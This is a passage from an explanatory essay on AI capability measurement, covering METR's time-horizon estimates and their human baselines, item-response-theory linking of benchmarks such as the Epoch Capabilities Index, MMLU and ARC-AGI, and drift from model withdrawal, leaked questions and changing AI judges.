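January's seven models covered nearly six doublings in time horizon, which gave the slope a standard error of 0.07. If the usable models covered only two doublings, from 4 to 16 hours, the same number of models with the same scatter would give a standard error of about 0.21. METR could not then distinguish a stretch of 1.26 from no stretch. It could protect the link between suites by keeping some medium-length tasks in every suite and re-running a few older models while companies still offer them.

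The update also includes tasks that are not scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

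Such tasks are closer to what AI research involves, but in a series based on them, the raters' standards may shift, as V-Dem's experts' may. A researcher who sees better AI proposals every quarter may start to call last year's good ones mediocre. METR could keep a sample of this year's proposals and have staff score them again next year, undated and mixed in with the new ones.

### Whose hours

The people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are also unfamiliar with the project, which greatly affects how long they take. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At the version 1.1 rate, time horizons take 10 to 18 months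 to grow by that much.

A mistake like this does little harm to a trend if it changes every task's human time by the same factor. Dividing all human times by five divides every horizon by five and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changes if the error depends on task length. Suppose METR timed typical engineers on one-hour tasks but exceptional ones, twice as fast, on 16-hour tasks. Typical engineers would need 32 hours for the longer tasks, so a rise in the horizon from 1 to 16 hours on METR's scale would actually be five doublings, not four. The true doubling time would then be 20% shorter than the published one.

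METR also has the fewest measurements for the long tasks. In version 1.0, it had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Version 1.1 has 31 such tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks across the whole suite rely on an expert's estimate. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, and 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three.

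Errors that large probably make the best models' horizons too high, since the tasks with the longest estimated times are partly those whose times METR overestimated most. Correcting for this might lower the horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

Leaving out failed attempts probably has the opposite effect. In the original study, 286 of 558 timed attempts on the main group of tasks succeeded, and METR used only those to set the times. If slower people tend to give up, the recorded time is too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The pseudonymous analyst also tried several other ways of handling the human times. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

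That is good evidence that the trend is more robust than any single point on it. But it doesn't cover the case where stronger people work on harder tasks. ErnestScribbler says this could change the doubling time and can't be tested with the public data.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI. They used results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, then plotted it against human time. METR's method assumes the relationship is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is straight over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the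 same on METR's chart.

The flat stretch may explain part of January's revision, because both versions of GPT-4 fall in it. A model that solves about half the tasks at every length from 2 to 30 minutes has no clear 50% point in that range, so a few new tasks can change its estimate a lot. GPT-4's drop from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may therefore reflect a small change in measured ability that looks large when expressed in minutes.

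Nguyen and Fithian's other result is more favorable to METR. The same statistical model estimates each AI system's ability without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these estimates nearly match METR's published horizons. The chart may therefore be a better record of growing ability than of growing task length. Outside software, the time a task takes humans can even fail to predict its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time predicted AI success poorly on tasks about understanding videos.

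### A reference that moves

The time people need to finish a task can also change. Suppose METR timed a task at 8 hours in 2024, and in 2027 engineers with AI assistants finish it in 2 hours. If METR adopts the new time, a model with an 8-hour horizon may drop to 2 hours without getting worse. If it keeps the old time, the trend stays intact, but "8 hours" now refers to a way of working that few engineers still use. The old time is the right choice for the series, provided that METR records when the task was timed, who did it and what tools they had. Timing new people on a sample of old tasks would show how much current practice has changed. The January revision changed the human times of 26 tasks, so the times need version numbers as much as the tasks do.

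Time horizons can't by themselves show when AI reaches "human-level" performance, because that requires comparing AI with people's success rates, not only their speed. Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that most human baselines are too weak or too poorly documented to support claims that AI has surpassed people. In METR's data, the professionals failed almost half of their timed attempts on the main group of tasks, so a 50% success rate may match theirs at some task lengths. Anyone setting a human-level threshold would also need to know whether some of those failures reflect a lack of patience rather than skill.

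One alternative is to find the task length up to which a model succeeds at least as often as people do. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* explores this idea, and its title shows how extreme the estimates can be. Let x be the number of doublings in task length beyond one minute, and suppose people's log-odds of success are 3 − 0.30x while a model's are 3.5 − 0.35x. The model then does better than people on tasks shorter than about 17 hours (x = 10) and worse on longer ones. If the model's log-odds fell by 0.32 per doubling instead of 0.35, the crossover would be at about 64 years (x = 25). A small error in the human baseline can have the same effect.

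According to the post, the horizons are very sensitive to the baseline, but a stronger baseline moves the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. That date applies to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and clearly specified. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Messier work and a need for background knowledge could account for much of that gap. A usable threshold would therefore have to specify the work as well as the people, for example "succeeds as often as software engineers of 2025 who are new to the project and have no AI assistant, on self-contained tasks that take them eight hours".

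## Putting different AI benchmarks on one scale

METR can measure tasks by how long they take humans, but most AI benchmarks produce only a percentage, which means little outside its own test. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a set of mock math competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, whose problems go up to research level. The model was the same, so the gap must come from the tests or the conditions under which they were run.

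Evaluators can link two benchmarks by running the same models, called anchor models, on both, as METR did with its two suites, so the benchmarks don't need to share any questions. A model can take both tests on the same day, and neither fatigue nor practice from the first will affect its score on the second.

### Three models and two benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the logistic curve from the first section to whole benchmarks:

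score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α, the counterpart of an item's discrimination, is high when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a narrow range. Rearranging the equation gives a straight line:

ln[score / (1 − score)] = α(C − D)

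The left side is the score's log-odds. Suppose two models, X and Y, take both an old and a new benchmark, and a third, Z, takes only the new one.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| Z | Not tested | 88% | 3.5 |

1. Set the old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The log-odds of X and Y on it are 1 and 2, so those are their capabilities.
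2. On the new benchmark their log-odds are about −3 and −1. One extra unit of capability adds 2, so the new slope is 2.
3. For Y, −1 = 2 × (2 − D), so the new benchmark's difficulty is 2.5.
4. Z has log-odds of 2 on the new benchmark. Since 2 = 2 × (C − 2.5), its capability is 3.5, and it would score about 97% on the old benchmark.

Linking the benchmarks requires two anchor models because the new benchmark has two unknowns, its slope and its difficulty. If only Y had taken both tests, an analyst might have assumed that the new slope was also 1. That would put the new difficulty at 3 and Z's capability at 5, doubling the apparent progress from Y to Z.

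Even with two anchors, the result is sensitive to small changes in an anchor's score. If the new benchmark has 100 questions and X gets 8 right instead of 5, Z's estimated capability rises from 3.5 to about 4.1, although Z's own answers haven't changed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have scores, so they used software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best predict all the available scores. They left out models with three or fewer scores, which add little information about how the benchmarks compare. Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*.

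Like school tests, the model has no absolute scale, so the researchers have to choose its unit and zero point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty to 0 and the slope to 1 for WinoGrande, a 2019 set of sentences in which the test-taker fills a gap with one of two words. The current index instead sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

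This choice doesn't affect comparisons within one fit, but it can affect comparisons between values published at different dates. Suppose the raw capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and a newer model are 1.9, 2.6 and 3.3, which puts the newer model at 170. If fresh data raise only GPT-5's estimate, to 2.7, the newer model drops to 165. When the index began, a 5-point difference like this corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly when the index is refitted, even if the model's own data haven't changed. Anyone building a time series should therefore take all the values from one fit.

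In the 2025 fit, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The estimate doesn't depend heavily on any few benchmarks, since dropping some at random 100 times gave a median of 0.54. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the estimate to 0.42.

That study's evidence for a change of pace is weaker. The best-fitting break came in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when Ho and colleagues ran the same method on simulated data with steady growth, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

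The size of a capability gain also depends on the curve used to relate capability to benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% and one from 88% to 95% as equal gains in capability. With the straight line, the first gain is about three times as large as the second. Overlapping benchmarks reduce this problem, because a model that scores near the top of one test often scores in the middle of another. The choice of curve hardly affects rankings, but it can affect claims that progress has sped up or slowed down.

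### From word puzzles to research mathematics

The scale covers both WinoGrande's fill-in-the-blank sentences and FrontierMath's research problems, and it isn't obvious that any single ability underlies both. Ho and colleagues concede that one number can't capture everything a model can do. They assumed a single ability anyway because that was the simplest version of a method hardly anyone had tried, and they defend the assumption by pointing to the results. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, meant to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks".

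The results support a strong common factor. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explains about 81% of the variation. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about identifying where photographs were taken, and Gemini models doing the reverse.

A common factor among today's models doesn't guarantee that the scale keeps its meaning over time. WinoGrande can't distinguish between the best current models, and the earlier models it could distinguish between would have scored about zero on FrontierMath, so the two ends of the scale are connected only through the benchmarks and models in between.

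Suppose language skill rose by 3 units from 2019 to 2022 and mathematical skill by 1. From 2022 to 2026, language skill stayed the same and mathematical skill rose by 4. If the early benchmarks test language, the later ones test mathematics, and models from 2022 link the two, the joined series rises by 3 + 4 = 7, even though language skill rose by only 3 over the whole period and mathematical skill by 5.

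Recent gains may be uneven. The acceleration that Epoch AI reported in April 2026 did not appear on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration there would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which cover narrower sets of skills and are easier to interpret.

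The choice of benchmarks also implicitly sets how much each ability counts. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) recommends asking, before adding a benchmark to a suite, whether it measures an ability that the suite already captures. Without this check, if mathematics tests became popular, a general index would gradually come to measure mostly mathematical ability.

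### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Costa's audit of the public record up to 12 August 2026 shows how much a link can depend on the way scores are expressed. It uses six models that had taken both MMLU and MMLU-Pro and fits a line:

new score = intercept + slope × old score

A slope of 1 means a plain shift, and any other slope means that the scale has stretched or shrunk, as METR's did.

| How the scores are expressed | Slope |
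|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.98 |
| Probit (a similar scale based on the normal curve) | 1.04 |
| Plain percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithms of the percentages | 1.98 |

Whether a new test appears to separate models better can depend on the scale used to compare their scores. Suppose the new test lowers every model's log-odds of a correct answer by 1.35. A model that scored 90% on the old test then scores 70%, and one that scored 70% scores 38%. The gap between them is unchanged in log-odds but grows from 20 to 32 percentage points. An analyst working in percentages would report that the new test separates models better, while one working in log-odds would report only that it is harder.

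Log-odds are a natural choice because percentages can't go above 100, but Costa notes that this doesn't make them the only correct choice. A slope of exactly 1 also wouldn't show that MMLU and MMLU-Pro measure the same thing, since MMLU-Pro has up to ten answer options instead of four and puts more weight on reasoning. A link describes how scores on the two tests are related in the models that took both, regardless of which abilities produced those scores.

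Six models are also too few to establish that the link is a plain shift. The 95% confidence interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa calculates that six shared models would reliably reveal only distortions of around 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 shared models for MMLU and about 31 for METR's revised suite.

Those numbers assume that additional models would have the same spread of ability as the existing ones. If the models' log-odds on MMLU were twice as spread out, with the same scatter around the line, about eight models would be enough. Evaluators should therefore choose anchor models from across the old test's range, and from several developers, instead of using whichever leading models have both scores.

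### Adding new questions to an old scale

Researchers add to benchmark collections as well as replacing them, and re-estimating everything after each addition would change the old results. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) borrows fixed-parameter calibration from PISA. The researchers choose 100 anchor questions from each dataset and freeze each question's estimated difficulty and discrimination. When a dataset is added, a group of reference models answers both the old anchors and the new questions, and the researchers estimate these values for the new questions only. Later models need to answer only the anchors.

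They tested the method on results from 395 models on six datasets and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, it predicted scores on the full datasets to within 2 to 3 percentage points. On the six datasets, its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. Averaging the scores on 100 random questions gave 0.91, so most of the method's advantage comes with smaller sets of questions.

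Habba and colleagues chose anchor questions with a range of difficulty and discrimination. When they instead chose the most discriminating questions, which tend to resemble one another, the predictions were much worse.

The experiment added datasets in random order, so it tested the statistics well but did not test drift. In practice, new benchmarks are usually harder than old ones, and new models are stronger than the reference models. Once every model solves an anchor question, it no longer helps to measure them, even though its difficulty estimate stays fixed. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes generating new questions near a model's limit whenever the model falls outside the range of the existing anchors.

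The method also needs many reference models. On the six datasets, its results were unstable with 25 models and became reliable only at about 100. School tests have hundreds of thousands of pupils and a few hundred questions, but AI benchmarks can have ten thousand questions and only a few dozen models, so each question's values are estimated from a few dozen answers.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 sets of conditions based on six real benchmarks. Traditional estimation methods could be too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question values when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

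When models' abilities fall into separate clusters, the difficulty of a question that lies between them is hard to estimate. Suppose 15 weak models have an ability of −2 and 15 strong ones have an ability of 2. A question with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0 would get about one correct answer from the weak group and 14 from the strong group. A question with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 0.5 would get almost the same results, so an analyst couldn't tell the two apart. Yet a later model with an ability of 0.25 would have a 59% chance of answering the first correctly and a 41% chance of answering the second correctly.

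These methods also change what counts as a good score. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates. Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. A model that solves only the first gets an estimated ability of about 0.86, and a model that solves only the second gets about −0.86. This makes sense if the first question is better evidence of ability. But if the first question has leaked, a correct answer to it is less trustworthy, and the estimate still gives it more weight.

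### The three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC originally stood for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. François Chollet, who created it, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many skills it has. The ARC Prize Foundation still describes all three versions as tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks.

| Version | Task | What the score counts | Early AI results |
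|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | Tasks solved | About 20% (2020 competition winner) |
| 2025 | The same, with longer chains of reasoning | Tasks solved | Below 3% (OpenAI's o3) |
| 2026 | Explore a game without instructions, work out the goal and reach it | Levels completed, and how few actions they took compared with people | Below 1% (leading models) |

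Early scores are low largely because the foundation looks for tasks that people can do and current AI can't. The competition scores in the first section also came from different systems, so they don't measure how much harder the test became.

An anchor model, meaning one tested on both versions, gives a better estimate of how much harder the second is. In April 2025 the foundation tested o3 at its medium setting, and it scored 53% on the first version and under 3% on the second. Going from 53% to 3% is a drop of 3.6 in log-odds. If the second version shifted every model by that amount, a model that scored 90% on the first would score about 20% on the second, and a model would need 97% on the first to reach 50% on the second. The first version was therefore almost saturated by the time the second became informative, so only a narrow range of models could link the two well.

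An analyst could still put the first two versions on one scale, with a wide margin of error, because the format and scoring stayed the same. The third version needs its own series because it tests a different mix of abilities (see the first section).

A chart that uses ARC-AGI scores to track "reasoning" can show progress on inferring rules from grids up to the second version, and on learning unfamiliar games from the third onward.

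### How AI testing itself drifts

AI benchmarks are subject to some kinds of drift that rarely arise in schools. Companies withdraw old models, and nobody outside can run them again, which is one reason METR couldn't update all its earlier values. Models with downloadable weights don't have this problem, but Costa's audit found no METR time horizon for any of the 35 it includes. So developers could switch off every model in the audit that could link METR's suites.

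Tools and computing budgets change as well. Ho and colleagues took many scores from outside sources, which don't always test every model with the same software. When a model had several scores from different settings, they used the highest. That is reasonable for estimating what a model can do, but it favours models tested more often. If settings alone make a score vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three results is on average 2.5 points above a single one. The estimated trend would be too steep if newer models had been tested more often.

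Leaked questions can do more damage to a link between benchmarks than to a single score, because an error in one anchor model's score also distorts the estimates for other models. In the three-model example, suppose Y had memorised some answers to the old benchmark and scored 88% instead of 82% as a result. Its true capability would be 1.5, and the new benchmark would have a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 1.75. The leak would have inflated the estimate of Z's capability from 2.25 to 3.5, even though Z was never given the old benchmark.

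Consistent rankings don't show that a benchmark measures the intended ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs, but whose best performers trained on the website that supplied its questions. Ho and colleagues looked for a related problem by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

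The last kind of drift comes from replacing the judge, the AI model that many benchmarks use to grade open-ended answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had eight judges grade the same stored answers. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the second-smallest raised agreement with the reference verdicts from 46% to 62% on one dataset. Successive releases of another judge, MiniMax, showed no reliable improvement. No judge was best on all four datasets.

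Similar accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable. If each is right on 75 of 100 comparisons and their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on 50. They can also favour different kinds of answer. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, and all the judges showed some preference for padded text. If a new judge has a weaker preference for length than the old one, a model that writes long answers will score lower even though the model hasn't changed.

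Taking several votes from the same judge barely improves accuracy, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. With the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. It is better to save the answers and have both the old and new judges grade them, as survey researchers do when they code the same answers under old and new rules.

### Preparing for the next revision

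Costa recommends that evaluators keep a standing panel of downloadable models and run them on every new test. A company can't withdraw weights that others have already saved. A model saved in 2026 also can't have trained on questions written in 2027, so leakage can't inflate its scores on them. Evaluators would also need to preserve the surrounding software, tool settings and computing budgets, or changes in test conditions would shift the panel's scores.

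Such a panel will usually be weaker than the models people most want to measure. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21 on that scale, a model 8 points behind one that scores 50% would score about 16%. That score is high enough to be useful, but most models in the panel would be much further behind. Evaluators would have to add new open models regularly and test some closed ones while they are still available.

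The second remedy is to publish results for each question instead of only the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes how these data can show whether a benchmark behaves like a measure of one ability or partly reflects things like answer format. They also let later researchers find questions that have become unusually easy for new models. Ho and colleagues used averages largely because many benchmarks release nothing else. Publishing these data can make the questions public, but evaluators could avoid that by keeping the text private and releasing a code number and a pass or fail for each question.

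Whoever revises a benchmark should run both versions on the same models, with the same tools, budget and judge. Judging by Costa's figures, this takes about two dozen models, or fewer if they cover a wide range. Each change of software or judge needs its own comparison, as when METR ran old and new tasks on old and new software. Because the right curve is uncertain, the published link between versions should include the slope in both percentages and log-odds, with its margin of error.

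Running the same models on both benchmarks would be worthwhile even for ARC-AGI's second and third versions. But it would give only a concordance, a table matching scores on one version to scores on the other. The table would stop being accurate if a developer trained its next model mainly on games.
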